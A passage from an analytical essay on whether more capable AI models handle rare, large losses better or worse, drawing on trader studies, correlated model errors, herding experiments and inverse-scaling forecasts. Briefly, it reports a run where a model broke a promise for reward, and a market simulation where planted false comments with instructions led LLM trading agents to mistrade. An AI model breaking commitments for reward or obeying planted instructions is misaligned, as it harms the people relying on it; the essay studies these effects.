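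If developers did charge the agent for the damage, risk aversion would greatly change its choices. Suppose an accident cost it $1,000. An agent that cared only about its average earnings would choose B if the chance of an accident were below 1 in 50,000. A risk-averse agent with α at 0.01 would choose B only if the chance were below roughly 1 in 110 million. That is far too cautious for most work, so developers would need to match α to the size of the losses they wanted to prevent. *Risk-Averse AIs* also warns that too much risk aversion could encourage petty theft, because an agent might prefer a near-certain $10 from theft to a larger but less certain payment for cooperating.

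Ordinary safety training may already make models more cautious. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) measured the risk preferences of 50 language models with five tasks, each repeated 100 times per model. In one task, a model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. The bet gains about 15 cents per dollar on average, yet some models bet nothing and others bet everything.

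The researchers then trained several models further on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The models stayed cautious even when a prompt told them to be more willing to take risks, and some refused to invest at all.

This training made models more cautious, whereas the o3 run, which had no safety training, made models more willing to break a promise for a reward. Released models usually go through both kinds of training, and neither study measured their combined effect on rare losses. A model that turns down a bet it would probably lose might still skip a safety check that almost never matters.

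General caution can also distort a model's judgement. Ouyang and colleagues asked models to predict companies' investment from transcripts of calls with investors. Light or moderate safety training sometimes made the predictions more accurate, but heavier training made the models consistently underestimate how much the companies planned to invest.

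## The view that skill brings better handling of risk

Judging risk is a skill, so one might expect people and systems that get better at their work to get better at judging risk too. On this view, gains in capability should mostly reduce blind spots.

One argument is that nobody does well for long without good position sizing. Suppose three traders each start with $100 and win 55 of 100 even-money bets, but stake different shares of their capital on each bet. The one who stakes 10%, the share that maximises long-run growth, ends with $165. The one who stakes 20% ends with $99, and the one who stakes 40% has about $1 left. All three are equally good at picking bets, so a firm that ranked them on results would favour the one who handled risk best.

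A skilled person can also learn about disasters without living through them. Reinsurers, for example, pool evidence from many similar risks. Pooling helps less with market crashes, which hit many funds at once, but a trader can still study crashes from before her time, and a language model's training text describes many of them.

### Learning on a London trading floor

The main evidence for this view in finance is a study by Coates and Page. A trading firm gave them up to 20 months of profit figures, from 2005 to 2007, for each of 53 traders, all men, with an average age of 29. The men traded futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date), mostly on bonds and shares, and usually held a position for seconds or minutes.

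| Group | Average monthly Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Traders in their first year | −0.04 |
| All beginners (two years or less) | 0.39 |
| Experienced traders | 1.02 |
| The DAX, for comparison | 0.53 |

The experienced traders' monthly ratio, multiplied by √12, is roughly equivalent to an annual ratio of 3.5. Their lead over the DAX was too large to put down to chance, while the beginners' results were not clearly different from the index.

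Coates and Page also used the relative length of the traders' index and ring fingers, a rough marker of exposure to testosterone before birth. This marker predicted how much risk a trader took but had no clear relation to his Sharpe ratio. That fits the idea that risk appetite and skill at handling risk are separate traits.

The experienced traders might just be the survivors of harsh selection. Coates and Page reply that if the firm had kept people who took large positions and got lucky, risk would rise with experience but Sharpe ratios would not. Their reply is mostly right. A lucky streak also raises a Sharpe ratio, but luck from before 2005 would not raise a trader's profits in 2005–2007 unless it continued.

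Selection for real skill is harder to rule out. Traders with low ratios may have left early, which would make the survivors look better even if nobody had learned anything. To check this, Coates and Page followed 27 traders who all had figures for the same 20 months. Their average ratio was 0.84 in the first five months, then 1.37, 1.35 and 1.54 in the next three five-month periods.

The group contains the same people throughout, so departures cannot explain the rise. Departures probably worked against it, because a trader with a terrible first five months might have lost his job before month 20 and dropped out of the group, while one with a terrible last five months would still be in it.

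A change in the markets is a better rival explanation. All 27 traders worked through the same 20 months, and three-quarters of the improvement came between the first period and the second. If short-term trading became easier around then, everyone's ratio would have risen. Coates and Page's conclusion that the traders were learning is plausible, but they had no comparison group to separate learning from easier markets.

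### The test of 2008

The financial crisis began just after the study ended. Coates and Page later asked the firm's managers how the traders had done in 2008. The 22 experienced traders still at the firm had made more money on average than during the study, and many had record years. Many banks and hedge funds lost more in 2008 than they had earned in the previous five years.

Coates and Page point to pay as a possible reason. These traders received a share of their profits and no year-end bonus, so a loss for the firm was also a loss for them. Coates and Page contrast this with bankers' one-sided yearly bonuses, which they suspect attract people with a large appetite for risk. If they are right, the traders' good results may owe as much to their contract as to their skill. The study did not include equally skilled traders on bank bonuses, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

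The traders' style also protected them. They rarely held positions overnight, so they could usually avoid crashes that happened while they slept. A turbulent market also gives short-term traders more price movements to profit from.

The postscript excludes traders who had left by 2008, including any the crisis had ruined. It also reports earnings rather than Sharpe ratios, so the survivors may have earned more by taking more risk. Still, if most of the experienced traders had been carrying a hidden crash risk, the 2008 crisis should have exposed it.

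Sharpe ratios can miss tail risk, as the crash insurer's record showed. These traders did not trade options, so they could not have hidden risk the way he did. But a trader can build up a similar risk with futures by doubling his stake after every loss. Suppose he starts each day with an even-money bet of $1,000 and doubles until he wins or has lost ten times in a row. He makes $1,000 on 1,023 days out of 1,024 and loses $1,023,000 on the other. Over 400 trading days, or about 20 months, he has a 68% chance of avoiding that loss.

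If all 53 traders had done this, at least one would almost certainly have had a disaster during the study. If only five had done it, there would be a 14% chance that none of the five had a disaster. The figures are therefore evidence that this kind of hidden risk was not common among the traders, but they cannot rule out a few cases.

The traders also had ideal conditions for learning, because they found out within minutes whether a decision had worked and could try again many times a day. Someone who insures against a crash that comes once in twenty years gets almost no feedback, so the traders' improvement is weak evidence that skill would help with such rare events.

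### Do professionals see rare losses more clearly?

If working with risk teaches people to recognise tail risk, finance professionals should notice it more readily than other people. Holzmeister, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *What Drives Risk Perception?*, compared 2,213 professionals with 4,559 laypeople in nine countries. Each participant saw charts of the possible yearly returns of nine investments and rated how risky each seemed, from 1 to 7. Every investment returned 6% on average, but the investments differed in how widely returns varied, how lopsided the returns were and how often extreme results occurred.

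Professionals and laypeople gave very similar risk ratings. Doubling the standard deviation, the usual measure of risk in finance, did not clearly change either group's ratings. Each rated investments with frequent gains and occasional large losses as less risky than symmetrical ones, by about a quarter of a point on the scale.

Both the professionals and the laypeople seem to have judged risk mainly by the chance of losing anything, which explained 85% of the variation in the professionals' average ratings and 79% in the laypeople's. By that standard, selling crash insurance with a 5% chance of losing $15 million is safer than tossing a coin for $1,000. When extreme results were more common, the lopsidedness of the results stopped affecting the ratings, but neither group treated the extremes as an extra danger.

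This fits poorly with the skill view, though the question had no correct answer. Someone can reasonably use "risky" to mean "likely to lose money" and still prepare for a large loss. Holzmeister and colleagues also asked how likely people were to invest. In their regression results, both groups were more willing to buy the investments with occasional large losses, although one sentence in the paper has this the other way round. The professionals came from many kinds of job, and the study did not pick out the most successful.

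### What professionals choose

Choices between gambles with known odds can show what risks people will accept. Bottasso, Duchêne and colleagues (2022), in *Higher Order Risk Attitudes of Financial Experts*, gave such choices to 173 people at a conference for technical analysts, who look for patterns in past prices. They compared the answers with those of 109 students and 3,457 Dutch residents in an earlier study.

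Five choices measured ordinary risk aversion. Each offered a certain sum, between 20 and 40 units, or an even chance of 65 or 5. Five more measured what economists call prudence, a dislike of risks that make a bad outcome worse. In one, the participant had an even chance of 90 or 60 units and had to accept a further coin toss to gain or lose 20. She could attach the toss to the good result or the bad one:

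- Attached to the good result, it gives 110, 70 or 60, with chances of 25%, 25% and 50%.
- Attached to the bad result, it gives 90, 80 or 40, with chances of 50%, 25% and 25%.

Both options have the same average, 75, and the same standard deviation, so their Sharpe ratios are identical, but the second option's worst outcome is much lower. The last five choices measured temperance, a preference for keeping two risks separate rather than facing both at once. In one, combining the risks gave a one-in-eight chance of ending with 30 units, while separating them guaranteed at least 60.

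| Average number of cautious choices out of five | Experts | Students | Dutch residents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk aversion | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Prudence | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Temperance | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The figures for prudence and temperance come from the version of the experiment that all three groups took. The experts were clearly less risk-averse and less prudent than the students, though about as prudent as the general public. According to the paper's conclusion, they were also less temperate than the students, but the difference in the direct comparison could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The experts were not more cautious than the students on any of the three measures.

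Everyone knew the odds, so none of this is a blind spot in itself. On the first five choices, the experts were arguably more sensible than the students. The gamble averages 35 units, so someone who wanted the highest average would take the certain sum only once or twice, and the experts came closer to that. Bottasso and colleagues could not tell whether finance attracts people who like risk or makes people like it more.

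*Good Thinking or Gut Feeling?* (Thoma, White and colleagues, 2015) also found that good reasoning and a taste for risk went together. Participants tried three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The 58 traders averaged 2.5 correct answers, compared with 1.5 for other bank staff and 1.3 for people outside finance. The traders also said they were more willing to take financial risks than people outside finance did, when asked about choices such as betting a day's income on a sporting event. So the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer doesn't make people avoid risk. It may help them see which risks are worth taking, but the study did not test that.

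### Where professionals do better, and where they do not

An experiment by John List and Michael Haigh gives the skill view some support. They gave traders at the Chicago Board of Trade and a group of students two choices, with payoffs that Abel (2025), in *Rethinking Economic Measurement Using Statistical Ensembles*, sets out:

- $7 for certain, or a 75% chance of $7, a 20% chance of $10 and a 5% chance of nothing.
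- A 25% chance of $7, or a 20% chance of $10.

The first choice is the same as the second, except that both options also include a 75% chance of $7. Under standard theory, what the two options share should not affect the decision, so anyone who takes the certain $7 in the first choice should also take the 25% chance of $7 in the second. Many people switch instead, a pattern known as the Allais paradox. According to Bottasso and colleagues' summary, the professionals switched in this way slightly less often than students.

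List and Haigh also combined the two choices into a compound gamble, in which participants picked one option from each pair and each pick had an even chance of counting. Abel concludes that the traders saw the gamble as a whole while the students naively treated its parts as separate. That reading is doubtful, because under the standard theory the best strategy is to pick the better option in each pair separately. It is safer to conclude that the traders were somewhat more consistent. Even a perfectly consistent trader can misjudge the chance of a crash, because in markets, unlike in the experiment, she isn't told the odds.

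Another experiment in Chicago tested more directly how people judge evidence. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2007) studied how people decide when they can see what others chose before them. An information cascade begins when people follow the earlier choices and ignore their own information. Over more than 1,500 decisions, the professionals were better than students at judging how informative the public signals were. The professionals behaved the same whether the task involved gains or losses, whereas the students behaved as if losses mattered more than gains.

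But professionals do not always do better than novices. Abbink and Rockenbach (2005) had students and traders from a German bank handle options in an experiment where the correct price did not depend on the chance of the underlying asset rising. The traders were less distracted by that irrelevant probability but performed worse overall, and the students learned to exploit more of the mispricing over time. Abbink and Rockenbach suggest that the traders relied more on intuition. Thoma and colleagues found no sign that traders in general favour intuition, so that reliance may have been specific to the task or the bank.

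In these experiments, professional experience seems to help people weigh evidence and stay consistent, but there is little sign that it makes them more alert to rare, large losses.

### Language models on the risk from AI

Language models' estimates of the risk from AI show a hint of the pattern that the skill view predicts. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, prompted 241 models from 33 developers to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Each model gave a best estimate and a 90% confidence range.

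The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to 13.2% at $16.

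With longer reasoning, the models' best estimates hardly changed, but the upper limits of their ranges rose to include worse outcomes. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper limit was 2.7 percentage points higher at maximum reasoning and 1.5 points lower with no reasoning.

If a blind spot about risk grew with capability, the most capable models would be expected to give the lowest risk estimates, but the more expensive models gave higher ones. A higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, though. Nobody knows the true probability, and if it were 1%, the expensive models would be further off than the cheap ones. Price is also a crude measure of capability, and newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones after allowing for price and other differences.

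The models may also be repeating what people have written. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of human opinion, shaped by later training. He cautions that "model outputs are not beliefs", and he used only one prompt, in English.

Even an accurate risk estimate would not show that a model handles risk well. Suppose an agent is about to change a database and says there is a 2% chance of corrupting it. Repairs would take 100 hours, and a backup takes one minute. At 2%, the backup saves two hours of repairs on average, and it is worth making at any risk above 1 in 6,000. The agent may still skip it, because its estimate may come from text about software failures while its behavior during tasks comes from rewards for finishing them. Training methods such as RLCR reward a model for stating its confidence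 accurately, but not for taking the precautions its estimate justifies.

The gap is wider still for Kauk's question because no decision depended on the answer, even when a model raised its estimated probability of extinction from 7% to 13%. Betting experiments, in which a model has to stake money on its judgement, test the skill view more directly, and some stronger models have avoided ruin in them.

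## The view that capable models fail together

Even if skill makes each model better at handling risk, a market full of skilled models could be more dangerous. Suppose 100 firms each let an AI agent trade for them, and each agent has a 1% chance per year of a ruinous mistake. If the mistakes are unrelated, an average of one firm fails each year. If the agents all make the same mistake at once, all 100 firms fail in one year out of 100, and none fail in the other years. Testing any single agent would show the same 1% risk in both cases.

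On this view, progress in AI moves markets from the first case towards the second. Ross and colleagues suggest that developers train their best models on overlapping data for similar goals, so the models come to detect the same things and react in the same way.

### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose N agents estimate what a share is worth. Each agent's error averages zero and has variance σ², and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. To find the variance of the average error, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the result is

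[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not contain N. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that this is a classical result from portfolio theory. It also explains why someone who owns hundreds of different shares still loses money when the whole market falls.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a realistic value for ρ. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. In earlier research on different questions, the correlation for human forecasters was usually 0.1 to 0.3. The table shows the standard deviation of the average error if each agent's error has a standard deviation of $10.

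| Number of agents | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Typical people (ρ = 0.2) | The three models (ρ = 0.77) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $3.16 | $5.29 | $8.91 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $4.56 | $8.79 |
| 10,000 | $0.10 | $4.47 | $8.78 |

At a correlation of 0.77, even an unlimited number of agents would be worth only 1/0.77, or 1.3, independent ones.

A group of better models can be more accurate than a group of weaker ones even if its errors are more correlated, because better models usually make smaller errors. Averaging a group's answers leaves a squared error of at least ρσ², where σ is the typical size of a model's error and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. This minimum is 20 for weak models with a σ of $10 and a ρ of 0.2, and 25.2 for strong models with a σ of $6 and a ρ of 0.7. With these values, the weak group is more accurate than a strong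 group of the same size once each has at least 14 models. If the strong models' correlation were only 0.5, the strong group would be more accurate at any size.

### Do better models share more errors?

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained, then measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs matched more closely. Capability and shared provider together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in how closely pairs matched, depending on the measure of capability, but two models from the same company were not clearly more alike than two from different companies. Across the panel, averaging the models together would never remove 0.010 of the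 variance, about half of a single model's 0.021.

The 21 pairs are much weaker evidence than 21 separate observations, because each model appears in six of them and one odd model could shift all six results. The remainders are also not always errors, since two models that both respond sensibly to a trend will have matching remainders too.

Random noise could also explain some of the pattern. Suppose all models share a component with a variance of 0.01, and weak models add random noise with a variance of 0.03 while strong ones add only 0.01. The correlation is then 0.25 among weak models and 0.5 among strong ones, but ρσ² is 0.01 in both groups. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per scenario, which reduces this noise but does not remove it. They do not report how the size of the remainders changes with capability, so their panel shows that correlation rises but not that the group's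 risk does.

Larger studies of exam questions also find that better models share more mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as capability rose, after adjusting for accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of questions with three wrong options each, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate pairs agreed more often, even when the models came from different companies.

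Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones right, and half the questions are easy. Both will be wrong on about 10% of questions, even if nothing but difficulty links their errors. An estimate that ignored difficulty and used only their overall accuracy of 75% would be about 6%. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank a lot and in some cases became negative. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and did not think difficulty explained their trend.

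This disagreement is hard to settle because researchers have to infer difficulty from the questions that models get wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, researchers will label those questions as hard, and the blind spot will not show up in the results. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models, which looked unrelated when compared only with each other but correlated once the comparison included other companies' models. The reason every model missed a crash matters for judging whether models add to the risk, even if it may not matter to those who bear the losses. If the crash was simply hard to foresee, human traders would probably have missed it too, and replacing them with models would not have added to the risk.

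Live trading calls also provide some evidence. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% after a fall. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. A correlation that high follows almost automatically from the unanimity, because "buy" calls on the same stock are right or wrong together. Zhang did not compare stronger models with weaker ones. The optimism was also not limited to AI, since 830 of Zhang's own 833 calls were to buy.

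Mixing models from different companies may help less than choosing models whose forecasts differ. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Grok 4 was only the third most accurate forecaster on its own, but it was the hardest member of the best group to replace because its forecasts were least like the others'.

### A market full of models

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in a single share. Its true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after two thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model. As copies replaced more of the random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. This held for all three models tested, so shared behaviour helped when the information was good. The pricing error was largest with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, because it placed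 more cautious orders.

The researchers then showed every agent eight comments in each round with the false claim that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and instructions to trade on a lower figure. When the value jumped to $120, a share was worth only about $92 to $96 by the comments' reckoning. The price was still near $100, so the agents sold when they should have bought. In a market of only model traders, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its level in a market of random traders.

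This result shows that a shared false story can turn helpful traders into harmful ones. It is weaker evidence of errors of judgement, because the comments included an instruction and the agents may just have obeyed it. A version with the same false claims but no instruction would have shown whether the claims alone changed the agents' behaviour. The study also did not include human traders, who might have given way to eight unanimous comments too.

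The simulation provides even less evidence about capability. Every model trader in a run was a copy of the same model, and copies share their errors however capable they are. The stronger models seemed more easily misled. Under the false comments, 68% of the Gemini model's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But three models would land in that order by chance one time in six, and stronger models may just be better at following instructions.

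### Models that herd less than people

Another experiment seems to point the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve researchers Hansen and Lee (2026) used four language models to repeat a herding experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and the current price. Before getting a private signal that is right 70% of the time, she says what she would do if it were good and if it were bad. A trader who would buy in both cases is ignoring her own information, and if most earlier traders also bought, she is herding.

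| Share of decisions | Professionals | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Price fully reflects earlier trades** | | |
| Follows own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Makes the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| **Price adjusts slowly to earlier trades** | | |
| Follows own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Makes the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

The models never herded in either version. When they did ignore their signals, they traded against the crowd.

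This was partly because they neglected useful evidence. When prices adjust slowly, earlier trades contain information that the price does not yet reflect, so herding can be profitable. In one case, four of the six earlier traders had bought and the price was 62. Using only the signal, Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way.

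After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was the best choice, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version, and their average profit rose from about 4 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that tuned its models for profit might therefore bring herding back. The four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### How both findings can hold

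Agents that herd copy each other, but agents can also make the same error without observing each other. In the herding experiment, a computer drew each trader's signal separately, so wrong signals tended to cancel out. If nine traders each follow a separate signal that is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. If all nine follow the same signal, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Hansen and Lee point out that traders' signals could become more alike if AI also interprets the news for them.

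One of their own variations produced a shared error without herding. When they made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad, so a market full of its copies would have failed together. The newer and more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not have this blind spot.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put both effects into one model (the second author is the Lee of the herding study). In a simple case, the average harm across agents is

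J/(1 − λ),

where J is the harm from a shock that hits all of them and λ is how strongly each agent responds to what the others do. If J is $10 million, the average harm is $10 million when agents ignore each other and $20 million when λ is 0.5. Hansen and Lee's results suggest that λ is low for models without special instructions. Ross and colleagues' false comments are an example of J, which remains even when λ is zero.

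Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents built on entirely different models could fail together if λ rises in a crisis. No experiment has tested whether λ does rise. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found no studies of herding among AI agents in live trading.

### Runs without a mistake

A market can also collapse when every agent judges the risk correctly. Suppose 100 people each have $100 in a bank that can raise only $6,000 at short notice. Everyone gets their money back with interest if they all wait, but only the first 60 are paid if they all rush to withdraw, so anyone who expects a rush should join it early.

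In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue that AI will make such runs faster. The first to sell in a crisis gets the best price, so a capable agent that sees one coming will sell at once. A crisis that once took days or weeks could then take minutes or hours. They expect AI to smooth out small fluctuations but make extreme events worse. Their argument is theoretical, although they cite the 1987 stock market crash and more recent flash crashes, where simpler trading programs caused trouble.

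*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven leading models in simulated bank runs, debt renewals and crowdfunding campaigns. Failures occurred across the models, and the rules that prevented them got enough agents to commit before a run could escalate. Better forecasts would not have the same effect, because withdrawing is the right choice for each agent once enough others are about to withdraw.

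## Do more capable models forecast reversals worse?

Many losses come from failing to foresee a reversal, though a bank run can happen even if everyone forecasts it correctly. In May 2026, Merrill and colleagues published the most direct test of whether stronger models are worse at foreseeing reversals. They asked 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, to forecast quantities that often grow quickly and then go through a regime change, which is a break in the process behind a series, such as a boom turning into a crash. At long range, the more capable models tended to give worse forecasts, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling.

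The finding depends on the scoring method. On yes-or-no questions about the same events, the more capable models did better.

### Scoring a whole forecast

Merrill and colleagues asked for five figures per forecast: the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. A 90th percentile of 2,000 cases means a 90% chance of 2,000 cases or fewer. The pinball loss scores one such figure. If τ is the percentile as a fraction, q is the forecast and y is the outcome, the loss is

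τ(y − q) if the outcome is above the forecast, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below.

At the 90th percentile, the penalty is therefore 0.9 points for each case by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each case by which it falls short. Raising the forecast by one case reduces the penalty by 0.9 if the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.1 if the outcome is lower. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a 90% chance of being lower, so forecasters do best by stating their true 90th percentile.

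| Forecast of the 90th percentile | Loss if 400 cases occur | Loss if 3,000 cases occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 160 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 960 | 700 |

If the outbreak ends at 400 cases, the forecast of 10,000 is off by six times as much as the forecast of 2,000. If the only other possible outcome is the larger outbreak, the higher forecast is better only when that outbreak is more than 80% likely.

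The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles, and lower scores are better. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) examines the loss at each percentile separately to determine whether one forecasting method beats another in the middle of the range or in the tails.

Merrill and colleagues then compared two rankings of the models, one by capability on the Epoch index and one by accuracy. A rank correlation of +1 means the rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

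### Strategy games

The main test uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players build rival civilizations. In the set-up described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a model reads a report on the game at turn 60, then forecasts quantities such as a civilization's treasury at seven later points, from 30 to 210 turns ahead. Nine models tested on facts in the report made almost no mistakes, so poor reading probably doesn't explain poor forecasts.

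The correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67 at the shortest range, 30 turns, and −0.42 at the longest, 210 turns. Correlations of this size mean that, of two models picked at random, the stronger one forecasts better roughly 74% of the time at 30 turns and 36% of the time at 210.

The pattern differed between quantities that often fall and quantities that rarely or never do.

| Quantity, 210 turns ahead | How often it falls | Correlation |
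| --- | --- | --- |
| Treasury | Drops over 40% from its peak in 91% of games | −0.46 |
| Territory | Declines in 35–48% of games | −0.36 |
| Population | Declines in 35–48% of games | −0.12 |
| Number of cities | Declines in 35–48% of games | −0.10 |
| Overall score | Rarely falls for long | +0.12 |
| Technologies known | Cannot fall | +0.22 |

The signs of the six results split exactly as they would if reversals were the problem. If the results were independent, that split would have a 1-in-64 chance of happening by luck. But this figure is rejected in the paper's appendix because all six quantities come from the same games, and a model that misjudges one will often misjudge the others. Only the treasury result is clear by itself. Without the treasury, the correlation at 210 turns shrinks to −0.26, which could easily be chance.

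The negative correlation doesn't depend on any one company's models. It remained when the researchers removed each of the seven developers' models in turn, and it strengthened to −0.68 when they kept only the strongest model from each of 16 families of releases. Among OpenAI's ten models, the correlation was −0.80 on the four quantities that often fall.

### Simulated epidemics

To find out what causes the pattern, Merrill and colleagues simulated epidemics with a standard model in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. The number of new infections each day is

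β × S × I / N,

where S is the number of susceptible people, I is the number infected, N is the population and β measures how easily the disease spreads. A share γ of infected people recover each day. If β is 0.4 and γ is 0.15, the number of infected people at first grows by 25% a day. It starts to fall once fewer than 37.5% of the population are still susceptible. A public health measure that halved β would slow the initial growth to 5% a day.

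The models saw 60 days of rising, unlabeled case numbers, then forecast up to 210 days ahead. In each epidemic, an intervention cut the transmission rate β by 30% to 70% after those 60 days. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, or −0.57 before the researchers added another weak model.

For comparison, the researchers made series that grew in a straight line and then crashed the same way. Stronger models forecast these more accurately, with a correlation of +0.61. When the straight-line series dropped permanently instead of recovering, the correlation was +0.70. So a crash alone does not produce inverse scaling, and accelerating growth seems to be necessary. The researchers did not test accelerating growth without a crash, so they have not shown whether the crash is also necessary.

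### Model size and later training

Comparisons between companies' models cannot separate the effects of size and training. Merrill and colleagues therefore tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each size comes as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as a version further trained to follow instructions. All four models continued the same 100 simulated epidemics and the same 100 straight-line series with no crash.

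| Typical (median) CRPS at 210 days | Epidemics | Straight-line growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, with later training | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, with later training | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Larger size and later training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them far worse than either did alone. Later training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and in 63% for the larger one. There was no such effect in forecasts 16 days ahead.

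The input format alone cannot explain the result. The test gave bare numbers to models trained to follow instructions, which might have hurt their performance, but the same models did well on the straight-line series in the same format. Later training also combines several components, including instruction-following, safety and reinforcement from human ratings, and the experiment cannot show which of them made the forecasts worse.

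Even after excluding the most extreme tenth of results at each end, the larger trained model's average error was about 36 quadrillion cases, in populations of at most a million. Growth of 25% a day for 210 days would multiply the initial number by about 10²⁰, so a model that continued the curve would make errors like this. The model had no label indicating that the numbers were counts of people. An epidemiologist who knew that would never make this mistake, and a language model with that information might not either.

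### Real outbreaks and booms

The best real-world evidence comes from 1,339 measles outbreaks in US states and territories from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine. The models were given 12 weeks of case counts and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.40 at 16 weeks and −0.41 at 20 weeks. This result is less robust than the one from the strategy games. Removing three versions of a single Mistral model halved the correlation at 16 weeks, to −0.20.

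Telling the models what kind of data the numbers represented also largely removed the inverse scaling on measles at 20 weeks. This matters in practice because a health agency asking a model for a forecast would normally name the disease.

The correlation was −0.49 for COVID-19 cases across 60 country series. House prices in 19 US cities and 12 episodes of hyperinflation showed correlations in the same direction, but Merrill and colleagues take those results as indicating only direction because the samples are small. Naming the subject removed the pattern for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation, even though models could usually recall the crisis when asked directly. Influenza showed no inverse scaling.

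The researchers chose COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation because a reversal had already happened in each. This is a serious limitation because a sample made only of reversals makes any forecaster who expects growth look worse. If nine out of ten similar booms had continued, a forecaster who expected growth could have been right overall and still done badly on the tenth. The measles sample is fairer because it includes every season with enough data and more than 50 cases at its peak, but all its forecasts begin before the peak.

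Another limit is that the tests on epidemics, housing and hyperinflation mostly used the lowest reasoning setting. When the researchers gave three of the strongest models more room to reason about measles, the correlation moved by less than 0.03 at long range. In the strategy-game test, the correlation among the 11 models that reasoned was −0.56, somewhat stronger than for the whole panel. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and Boppana, 2026) reports that language models largely settle on a forecast before they start writing out their reasoning, so more reasoning may change little.

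### Why yes-or-no questions show improvement

Some of the strategy-game questions were yes-or-no versions of the same forecasts, such as whether a treasury would exceed a certain amount. Stronger models did better on these paired questions, with a correlation of +0.45. The researchers then converted the five-figure forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts. For the four quantities that often fall, the correlation between capability and performance was +0.50 when they scored the answers with the Brier score and −0.51 when they scored the same answers with CRPS.

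For example, suppose two forecasters both put the median number of cases at 500, but one gives a 90th percentile of 2,000 and the other gives 10,000. Both therefore give a 50% chance of more than 500 cases. If 400 cases occur, both get a Brier score of 0.25, but their pinball losses at the 90th percentile are 160 and 960.

CRPS can also be written as a sum of Brier scores over every possible threshold:

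CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

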